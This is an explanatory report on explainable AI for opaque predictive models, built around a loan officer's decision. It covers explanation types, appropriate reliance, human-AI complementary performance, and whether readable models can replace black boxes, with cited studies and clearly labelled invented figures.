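# Accurate black-box models with explanations: how to build them and test whether they improve human decisions

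## What an explanation layer is and what it is meant to do

An explanation layer is a separate component that explains a predictive model's output to the user without changing that output. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use such models to estimate whether someone will repay, claim, fall ill or reoffend, and many of the more accurate ones work in ways that no user can follow. The layer is meant to show users some of the grounds for a prediction so that they can better judge when to act on it. The field that builds and tests these layers is called explainable AI, or XAI.

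A bank loan officer is reviewing a nurse's application to borrow 15,000 over four years. The nurse moved to the country three years ago, changed hospitals eight months ago and paid two bills late last spring. The bank's model predicts that he will default, with an estimated probability of 62%. The officer can follow the model and decline, or overrule it and lend. If she sees only the prediction, she has little beyond the model's general track record and her own reading of the file to help her judge whether the model is wrong in this case.

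### The model and the layer

The bank's model is a black box, meaning a predictive model whose workings a person cannot follow from input to output. This can be because the model is too complicated to read, like a deep neural network, or because it is a company's trade secret, like COMPAS, which scores the risk of reoffending. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) discusses both kinds.

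Decision trees, if-then rules and linear models are the standard examples of models that people can read, but they can grow too large to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can take in a linear model with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if every weight is visible. The usual explanation for why a bank would choose an opaque model is that readable models predict less well, though this is contested.

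A built-in explanation comes from the model's own workings. With a small decision tree, for example, the explanation is the path from the root to the final leaf. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, often by altering the inputs and observing how the output changes. Because it is a separate calculation, it can misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a completely faithful explanation often has to be a complete description of the model, so they settle for one that matches the model's behaviour close to the case in question. An officer who reads a post-hoc explanation therefore has to consider whether it misdescribes how the model reached its prediction, as well as whether the prediction about the applicant is wrong.

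"Post-hoc" describes how an explanation is produced, whatever the model underneath. For example, *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a diabetes-risk dashboard for nurses and physicians that uses post-hoc scores to explain a logistic regression, a linear model that is not especially opaque.

The explanation layer doesn't change the model's predictions, so it doesn't change the model's accuracy. It can improve lending only by changing what the loan officer decides. If she likes an explanation but makes the same decision she would have made without it, the bank's loans are no better, though the bank may still benefit in other ways, such as having an answer for an applicant who complains.

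### Three explanations of one application

Suppose that the bank's developers have built three explanations for the nurse's application. The figures are invented.

- A model-centric explanation, in this case a list of feature scores. The model's average prediction is a 20% chance of default. Eight months in the current job adds 21 points for this applicant, the two late payments add 17 and his existing debts add 10, while his savings take off 6. That makes 62%.
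- A similar past case. In 2021 another hospital employee took out a loan of about the same size, with seven months in her job and two late payments behind her. She stopped paying after a year and a half.
- A dataset description. The training data consist of 48,000 loans that the bank granted between 2016 and 2023. About 1% of them went to people who had lived in the country for less than five years. The data contain no outcomes for applicants whom the bank turned down.

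The officer can use each explanation differently. She can check the feature scores against what she knows about lending. Nurses sometimes change hospitals for better pay, so eight months in a job may mean less for him than for most borrowers. With the past case, she has to judge how similar the two borrowers are, and even if they are very similar, one default is weak evidence that the other will default. The dataset description gives her a reason to doubt the model on applicants like him, since only about 480 of the loans went to recent arrivals, but it contains nothing about his own finances. A participant in *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) reasoned similarly about a university admissions model. He said that if he came from India and saw that Indians made up 1% of the training data, he would suspect that the model lacked the data to judge him.

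The feature scores and the past case are local explanations because each concerns one prediction. A global explanation concerns the whole model, such as a ranking of the features that matter most across all applicants. The dataset description is also global, since it is the same for every applicant. One screen can combine local and global information. Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues showed each patient's measurements against the distribution for all patients in the records, and a similar display could show the officer where the nurse's debts fall among those of past borrowers.

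None of the three settles whether the nurse will default. They give the officer material for a judgment that she still has to make.

### What "data-centric" means

The labels for explanations in this literature are confusing. Anik and Bunt use "data-centric explanation" for a description of the training data written for end users. It covers how the developers collected the data, who is in them, what uses they suit, what problems they have, and some general facts. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, cite that work and use the term in much the same sense, for explanations that draw on patterns in the training data. Their standard example of a model-centric explanation is SHAP. SHAP and LIME are among the best-known methods for scoring how much each input feature contributed to a prediction.

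In *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021) define model-centric and data-centric explanations differently. They class LIME and SHAP as data-centric, and reserve "model-centric" for a method that translates a trained model into logical constraints and uses a solver to find the smallest change to the inputs that would flip the prediction. This makes some sense, because the solver works on the model alone and can find such a change in a region with no data, while SHAP scores depend on values sampled from a dataset. But the same SHAP chart is then model-centric in one paper and data-centric in another, so readers who compare findings on "data-centric explanations" have to check what each study showed its participants.

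From here on, a model-centric explanation describes how the model treats its inputs, through feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. (A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, if the nurse had been in his job for two years, the model would have predicted "will repay".) A data-centric explanation draws on the training data, either by showing single cases, which makes it example-based, or by describing the whole dataset. This definition agrees with *Data-Centric Explanations* and also covers work such as *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), which applies the term to tracing a model's behaviour back to individual training examples.

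Counterfactuals are hard to classify. Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues follow an earlier survey in calling them example-based, and they count what-if exploration, where the user edits an input and watches the prediction change, as data-centric. This report classes both as model-centric. The nurse with two years in his job is a hypothetical applicant with no repayment record, so the officer can learn from him only how the model behaves.

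"Hybrid" also has different meanings in different papers. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) compares dashboards and uses "hybrid" for the one that combines model-centric and data-centric explanations. *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* (Lai, Carton and Tan, 2020) uses the word for a human and a model working together.

### Relying on the model appropriately

If the nurse would repay, the model's advice to decline him is wrong, and the officer's accepting it is over-reliance. If he would default, the advice is right, and her rejecting it and lending is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and her own judgment when it is wrong.

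Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, so people can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it looks like the best option available. A client may also trust the adviser in general but ignore the advice on one occasion. If loan officers report high trust in the model in a survey, their answers are therefore weak evidence of how they use it and no evidence that they use it well.

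The officer can also agree with a prediction without relying on it. If she had decided to decline before she saw it, the prediction only confirmed her view. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide once before seeing the advice and once after, and they exclude cases where the first decision matches the advice.

Researchers have not settled on what makes reliance "appropriate". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found that researchers still defined it in different ways. In an older view from automation research, reliance is judged only by the result. If a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, always following the machine counts as appropriate. In the more recent view, reliance is judged case by case, by whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

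Which view makes sense depends on whether the model's errors follow a pattern. If they are random, an explanation cannot help the officer spot them, and she cannot do better than follow whichever is more accurate on average, her own judgment or the model's. If they follow a pattern, such as too many recent arrivals wrongly marked as defaulters, she has a chance of catching them. Case-by-case reliance is worth aiming for only when the errors have a pattern, and Schemmer and colleagues restrict their definition to that situation.

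A loan officer waits years to learn whether the applicants she approved repay, and never learns whether those she declined would have. An experimenter can score every decision by using old loans with known outcomes.

### The hypothesis

The first AI systems reasoned with symbols and logical inference, and *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that researchers have studied how to explain such systems since the field began. The question became pressing again once accurate models had become opaque. In August 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA announced its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* programme. Its call for proposals asked for models and explanation techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) credits the announcement with bringing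 the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use. The programme's evaluation framework, as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes it, assumed that explanations improve users' mental models and their performance, and that appropriate trust follows. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), though critical of the field, still treats calibrating users' trust as the main purpose of post-hoc explanation.

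A second motive was to combine human and machine judgment. Models had begun to match experts on some tasks, but they absorbed bias from their training data and did badly on cases unlike those data. There were also ethical and legal objections to full automation. Lai and colleagues describe the ideal as a person and a model who together do better than either alone, which the literature calls complementary performance. A person who follows every prediction only does as well as the model, so to do better they have to overrule it when it is wrong.

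Explanations are meant to help people use a model's predictions, on the hypothesis that a person who sees the grounds for a prediction can tell good advice from bad. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early version of this hypothesis, using the example of a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses her medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction.

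They also examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. The explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheist class. Anyone can see from this that the classifier would fail elsewhere. But the example shows how an explanation helps people judge a whole model, while the loan officer has to judge one prediction from a model that is presumably sound in general.

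Much of this work also shifts from helping people judge predictions to getting them to accept predictions. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) observes that an explanation can expose a wrong prediction as well as support a right one, and that research that aims to raise trust neglects the use of explanations to expose errors.

In 2020, Lai and colleagues knew of no study in which explanations had significantly improved people's accuracy, except by making them trust a model that was more accurate than they were. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that feature scores, the most common kind of explanation, rarely produced appropriate reliance or complementary performance, though a few studies had reported success. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was a single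 recommendation and by 3.8 points when it was broken down into parts. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. This is roughly what one would expect if explanations make people more likely to follow any advice and most of the advice is right, so a higher appropriate-reliance score doesn't necessarily mean that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

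The hypothesis holds only if several conditions are met. The explanation has to be faithful, or the officer is checking reasons that played no part in the prediction. She has to understand it, know something about lending or this applicant that bears on the reasons she sees, and be willing to act on it. The reasons must also look worse to her when the prediction is wrong than when it is right, and this condition looks the weakest. While "Posting" is an absurd reason to call someone an atheist, eight months in a job is a sensible reason to expect trouble with a loan. It would appear on her screen with the same 21 points whether the nurse repays or defaults. To tell the two cases apart, she would need a fact the model lacks, for instance that he changed hospitals because the new one offered him a permanent contract.

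## Finding out what the person and the model each know

The loan officer would have an advantage over the bank's model if she knew about the nurse's permanent contract. The model has an advantage too, because it draws on 48,000 past loans and may reflect patterns that no officer has noticed. Such differences in the information available to a person and a model about a case are called information asymmetry. An explanation can help the officer choose between her judgment and the model's only when one is right and the other is wrong, so the bank should find out how many such cases it has before it builds an explanation layer.

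### Different facts and different skill

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) names two sources of possible gain from pairing a person with a model, and illustrates the effect of each in two empirical studies. The first is information asymmetry, where the person and the model have different facts. The second is capability asymmetry, where they have the same facts but differ in how well they use them. For example, a radiologist and a model may look at the same X-ray and each catch fractures that the other misses.

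The two sources need different remedies. If officers have facts the model lacks, the bank can add those facts to the model's inputs or make sure officers have time to use them. If officers have the same file as the model but read it less well, more facts will not help much, though an explanation that points to the two late payments might.

The boundary between information and skill is blurred in practice. What can be learned from 48,000 loans could count as information that the officer lacks or as skill in reading a file. A developer can still measure how much useful information people's decisions leave unused without first determining why.

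### How much the team can gain

Complementary performance has a simple formal definition, which Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, take from earlier work. It needs a set of cases with known outcomes and a loss, meaning a measure of error such as the share of wrong decisions. The team achieves complementary performance if

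L(team) < min(L(person), L(model)),

that is, if the team makes less error than the better of the two would make alone.

Suppose that an officer and the model have separately judged 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. The figures are invented.

| Who is right | Cases | Right if the model decides | Right if the officer decides | Right if the team always picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
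| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 | 90 |

The model gets 80 of the 100 cases right, and the officer gets 70. If the officer always chose correctly between the two answers, they would get 90 right. Better choices about when to rely on the model can therefore add at most 10 cases to the model's score, however good the explanation. Only a better model, a better-informed officer or an answer that neither had reached alone could help with the 10 cases that both get wrong.

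The officer will not choose perfectly. If she always keeps the answer when she and the model agree, the team's score is 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR, where RAIR is the share of the 20 cases in which she switches to the model's right answer and RSR is the share of the 10 in which she keeps her own right answer. Even if she keeps her own answer in all 10, she has to switch in more than 10 of the 20 to beat the model. If she keeps it in only 5, she has to switch in more than 15. If she tosses a coin at every disagreement, the team will score 75 on average, which is better than she does alone but worse than the model.

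Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version. When the model is more accurate than the person and the person never changes an answer they agree on, the team is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. The result is exact because it follows from counting right and wrong overrides, but it doesn't help predict whether a given officer's overrides will meet that condition.

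They also counted who was right in seven clinical studies, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. In three of the seven, clinicians with the AI did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. A study of knee MRI scans with a simulated AI had results close to those in the table above. Both the AI and the radiologist were right in 62% of decisions, only the AI in 18%, only the radiologist in 14% and neither in 5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would have scored about 95%. The AI alone scored 80%, the radiologists alone 76%, and the radiologists with the AI 77%.

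Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's readiness to correct it. Their own counts don't fit that explanation well. When the radiologists started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 decisions. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 46 of 284. The other three studies without a gain show the same pattern. Clinicians kept about 85% of their right answers against wrong advice, and accepted right advice in fewer than half of the cases where it would have corrected them. They were less accurate than the AI mainly because they ignored its correct advice.

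In the three studies where the team beat both the clinicians and the AI, the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. The largest gain, about nine percentage points, comes from a study with only 12 X-ray images, so it may not replicate.

### How often only one of them is right

The room for improvement depends on how often the person and the model make the same mistakes. In the table, their errors have a correlation of about 0.22. If the correlation rose to 0.76 while the model still got 80 cases right and the officer 70, she would make all 20 of the model's errors too, so she could not improve on it by choosing between their answers.

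In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) looked at cases that only the person or only the model gets right, and tried to predict which of them would be right. They call these cases the complementary region. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using five facts such as age and occupation. The researchers chose cases on which the model was right 70% of the time, about the same as unaided people in a pilot. Each participant judged 20 cases, and software turned the answers into if-then rules that the participant could correct. To estimate how likely that participant was to get a new case right, the researchers applied the rules to the ten most similar past cases and counted the right answers, giving more weight to closer cases. They then compared this estimate with the model's confidence.

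In a test with 30 people, the method correctly labelled 76.4% of the cases in the complementary region, against 66.7% for a method that used only the model's confidence. Ma and colleagues suspect that the improvement was modest because people and the model complemented each other little, meaning there were few cases that only one of them got right. This is plausible for this task, because both worked from the same five facts and the participants knew nothing else about the people in question.

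In another small study, they found that people's stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A bank that wants to know which applications its officers judge well should therefore check their record on similar applications, not just ask them how sure they are.

Several papers from 2026 address the general question of when a person assisted by an AI can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a condition from how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's. When the overlap is low, the assisted person outperforms both until the AI becomes so capable that it does better alone. When the overlap is high, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from misusing its advice outweighs the little she learns from it. The assisted person can then outperform both only if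 the AI is moderately capable, and this range of capability narrows as the overlap grows. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between human and model errors, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make a model err on different questions from people had limited effect.

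Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that when the correlation between a person's and a model's errors is above an exact threshold, no way of combining their answers and confidence scores can beat the better of the two. When each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they put the threshold at 0.8. They tested the claim on 4,000 person-model pairs classifying images into 16 categories, for which the threshold is lower. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

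This result supports the general claim that shared errors limit the gain, but the threshold is unreliable because the formula fails at realistic accuracies.

For two equally accurate members, the formula reduces to a²/(1 − a), where a is their accuracy. This gives a threshold of 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 3.2 at 80%, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu say that the formula is exact only near chance. They also write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, although their threshold rises with accuracy. The theory covers only rules that combine two answers and two confidence scores, so it leaves out any officer who knows about a permanent contract.

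### Estimating what a signal would add

The 100-case table shows how much a perfect choice would gain, but not what information would make that choice possible. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how much a signal could add to the decisions people already make. A signal can be any piece of information, such as a field in the file or the model's prediction. Its value is how much better an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the best action, would do with both the signal and people's decisions than with those decisions alone.

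The estimate needs a payoff for each combination of decision and outcome. In their example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella costs 100 and carrying one on a dry day costs 50, so the ideal decision-maker takes it whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in three. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the person's decision, the signal and the outcome.
2. Train one model to predict the outcome from the person's decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the signal together.
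3. For each case, find the best action under each model's probabilities and score both actions against what happened.
4. Average the difference between the two scores. This is the value that the signal adds.

The 100 applications show why this is worth doing. Suppose an ideal decision-maker sees only the two yes-or-no answers, and the split in the table is the same for yes answers as for no answers. The model is right in 20 of the 30 cases where it and the officer disagree, so the ideal decision-maker always sides with the model and gets 80 of the 100 right. The officer is right in the other 10 disagreements, but her answers add nothing because the decision-maker can't tell those 10 cases from the 20.

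Now suppose the bank also records whether each applicant has a permanent contract. Ten of the 30 disagreements concern applicants who have one. The officer is right in 8 of those 10, but in only 2 of the other 20. The ideal decision-maker sides with her on the 10 and with the model on the rest, and scores 60 + 8 + 18 = 86, six more than without the contract field.

A low value means either that the signal has no bearing on the outcome or that people already use it. A high value means that people could, in theory, do better by using the signal. Guo and colleagues applied the method to judgments from 5,524 people about whether videos were deepfakes. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the information that an ideal decision-maker could have used, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%, so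 they left much of the information in the predictions unused. The method also showed that whether a face flickered would have improved people's judgments more than the model's predictions, which suggests that people were overlooking it.

They also tested whether the estimate predicts which model helps people more. In their experiment, 421 people each guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then saw a model's prediction and revised their guesses. The researchers disguised two features so that people could not interpret them. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to keep the two models about equally accurate. The six-feature model's estimated value over people's own guesses was 4.6 percentage points of error, and the four-feature model's was 2.0.

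When people used the models, the difference almost disappeared. Their error fell by 6.2 points with the six-feature model and by 6.0 with the other, and the intervals overlap. A new kind of explanation helped more. It highlighted the features through which the six-feature model added to what people already knew. With it, error fell by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 with ordinary SHAP scores and 6.0 with no explanation. The researchers measured improvement over people's own first guesses, so the experiment doesn't show that people beat the model. They also built the information gap into the task, so it doesn't show that the highlights would work in a bank.

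To use the method, a bank has to record each officer's decision before she sees the prediction, and it can include only loans it granted.

### What an explanation can add for an ideal reader and a real one

A feature-score chart contains no facts about the nurse that were not already in his file. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this observation into a proof. If a method computes an explanation only from the model's inputs and its prediction, the explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both:

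R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction),

where R is the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. The inputs and the prediction fix what the explanation will be, so the ideal reader could have computed it herself, and seeing it cannot change her estimate of whether the nurse will default. By the same argument, even the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who has all the model's inputs.

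Unlike an ideal reader, a real officer may take in only part of a file, or judge the risk correctly and still choose badly. An explanation can help with the first problem by making connections in the file easier to see. An officer who skimmed past the two late payments may notice them when she sees that they added 17 points. The explanation may also remind her of something she knows about the applicant, but it cannot supply a fact that neither she nor the model has.

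*Explanations are a Means to an End* builds a benchmark on this result, with three quantities to estimate. The first is how much an ideal reader would gain from knowing the details of each case rather than only the overall default rate. If this gain is small, no explanation can help much. The second is how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided. The third is how much better people actually decide with the explanation than without it.

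The benchmark can also test whether an officer has private knowledge. If an ideal reader would do better with the model's inputs and the officer's decisions than with the inputs alone, those decisions contain information that the inputs don't. This may be the most useful check for a bank, because it doesn't require a list of what officers know.

The three researchers applied the benchmark to two earlier studies. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided judgments contained little information, which left much room for improvement. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's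 own judgments lacked, and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

The comparison fits the idea that explanations help most where people have most to learn, but two studies analysed after the fact are weak evidence for it. Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by 7 points, and the interval for that gain overlaps with the one for the real highlights. This result fits the idea badly, because much of the improvement may have had little to do with which words the model used.

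### Whether complementary performance is the right goal

Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating complementary performance as the gold standard for human-AI teams. They make four objections:

- It lacks a clear theoretical basis. To say that people and models differ in information and capability does not explain how a team reconciles two conflicting judgments.
- It is retrospective. The officer cannot use it to decide about the nurse, and a past gain may disappear when the bank updates the model or the applicants change.
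- It concerns only relative accuracy. A poor team can pass by being less bad than its members, and a gain on average can hide a loss for one group, such as recent arrivals.
- It ignores the size and cost of the gain. A team passes if it gets one more case right, even if officers spend twice as long on every file.

They propose to keep complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside validation, monitoring and fair treatment of different groups. A way of working can be reliable without it. If a model never erred, no team could beat it, but an officer who always followed it would be perfectly reliable.

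Campagner and colleagues cite this argument with approval, and their work can partly answer the first objection because they specify exactly how a team must resolve disagreements to win. It doesn't answer the second objection, about retrospection, because their conditions also require known outcomes. However, that objection applies equally to ordinary accuracy, and nobody takes it as a reason to stop measuring accuracy.

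The objections about cost and relative accuracy matter more to a bank. If an officer's review of 100 cases yields two more right decisions than the model alone, the bank has to decide whether those two are worth her time. The standard of beating the model alone can also be too strict. Where the law or the bank's own policy requires an officer to make the decision, a system that raises her score from 70 to 79 is still an improvement, even though the model alone would have scored 80.

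## Deciding whether an opaque model is needed

The bank needs an explanation layer only because its officers cannot read the model. If a model they could read predicted defaults just as well, the bank could use it without the layer. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how often such a model exists.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wants organisations that make high-stakes decisions to use readable models from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

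Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of a black box's predictions. If it reproduced all of them, the bank could use it in place of the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of loan applicants differs from it on one in ten, and the loan officer doesn't know which ones.

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, an explanation that uses race could match the predictions well, and a judge could wrongly conclude from it that the model predicts someone will be arrested because he is black. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race.

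Her argument works against simplified copies of a model, but not against every statement about the model. For example, to check the claim that the model would have approved the nurse if he had been in his job for two years, the bank can change that input and run the model again. Her separate objection to counterfactuals is that the smallest change to the inputs may not be the easiest for the applicant to make.

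She also argues that opaque models are hard to combine with facts from outside the database. An officer who knows about the nurse's permanent contract could see from a short points table how much his eight months in the job count against him, and discount them. With a black box, the officer has to trust that the 21 points on the feature-score chart match what the model did.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as income or number of late payments. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as the explained black boxes, and her own team won a prize with a readable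 one. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

Her explanation, which she presents as a conjecture, is that a finite dataset often allows many different models to perform almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. This gives the bank a reason to look for a readable model, though it may not find one.

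### How large the accuracy gap is

Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels and sounds, and nobody could make sense of a short list of rules about pixels. But she points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. If the bank wanted to predict default from scanned payslips or letters, it would probably need a black-box model for at least part of the work.

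The evidence on tabular data is mixed. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, compared three black boxes with several readable models on four public datasets. The best black box beat the best tree or rule list, each limited to fewer than 30 rules or leaves, by 1.2 percentage points in predicting income, 1.8 in predicting juvenile delinquency and 2.3 in predicting whether police would frisk someone. The gap was 9.6 points in predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, but that test set had only about 400 cases, and the three black boxes differed from each other by 7 points on it.

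Some newer readable models come closer to the accuracy of black boxes. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), one scored 0.8430 on health-survey data, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a widely used black box, and 0.8440 for the most accurate black box. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences under 0.005 as negligible. The readable model also took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the most accurate black box took about 19 minutes. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that matched the black box XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on three.

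The bank should try more than one readable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen of them on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually performed best at predicting quantities. The ranking was less predictable for sorting cases into categories, which is the bank's task.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds to Rudin by comparing models on AUC, which in lending would be the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The black box reached 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900. The researchers then built predictors from the explanations alone, and the one built from SHAP scores reached 0.895. A bank with similar results could keep the more accurate model and lose little of what the readable one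 would have conveyed. However, an unfaithful explanation can also yield a good predictor, as the researchers acknowledge, so Rudin's objection about faithfulness still stands.

Rudin now makes a narrower claim. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), she and her co-authors say that single trees match the accuracy of black boxes mainly where outcomes are noisy, and that a gap remains elsewhere. Loan default is presumably noisy, since one of two borrowers with identical files may lose his job and default. I therefore expect the accuracy gap in lending to be small, but the bank can measure it.

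### Pricing the gap

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Set aside test loans before training anything, and delete any input that staff recorded after the lending decision, such as a note from the collections department. Such inputs give away the outcome and make every model look better than it is.
2. Train a black box and several readable models on the remaining loans, with equal effort on each. Rudin complains that researchers often tune their own method carefully and its rivals badly.
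3. Run the best of each kind on the same test loans, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
4. Put a price on the errors.

Suppose the bank sets aside 10,000 of its 48,000 loans, and 2,000 of those 10,000 defaulted. The bank loses 6,000 on average when it approves a borrower who defaults, and it misses out on 1,500 in profit when it rejects one who would have repaid. All the figures are invented.

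| | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 800 | 860 |
| Good borrowers declined | 600 | 620 |
| Loans judged correctly | 8,600 (86.0%) | 8,520 (85.2%) |
| Cost of errors | 5,700,000 | 6,090,000 |

The black box is 0.8 percentage points more accurate. To estimate how much of this difference could be luck, the bank only has to look at the loans that one model got right and the other got wrong. Say there are 720 of them, with the black box right on 400 and the readable model right on 320. With 10,000 test loans, the standard error of the difference is about √720 / 10,000, or 0.27 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 points. If the bank had decided in advance to accept a loss of accuracy of up to one point, this test would not show whether the readable model meets that limit, because the interval includes values above and below one point.

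The readable model costs 390,000 more per 10,000 applications, or 39 per application. If 240 of the 720 loans ended in default, the 95% interval for the 390,000 figure runs from about 200,000 to 580,000.

But the officers make the final decisions, so the bank also has to consider how they use each model. At 6,000 per default, the readable model would pay for itself if officers using it avoided 65 more defaults per 10,000 applications than officers using the black box with its explanation layer. The break-even difference is below 65 once the bank counts the cost of building and maintaining that layer.

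### Whether people decide better with a readable model

People can struggle to use even a model that researchers call readable. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out such models' predictions by hand, or to say how a prediction would change if an input changed. Participants made more mistakes as the models required more operations.

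*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether readability improves decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its prediction. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

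People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by simply following the model.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. In the first experiment, participants who could see that coefficient corrected the estimate less than participants who could not, even though the coefficient was the reason for the error. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used prices scaled down to typical US levels.

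The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, though any warning might lead people to correct a price more.

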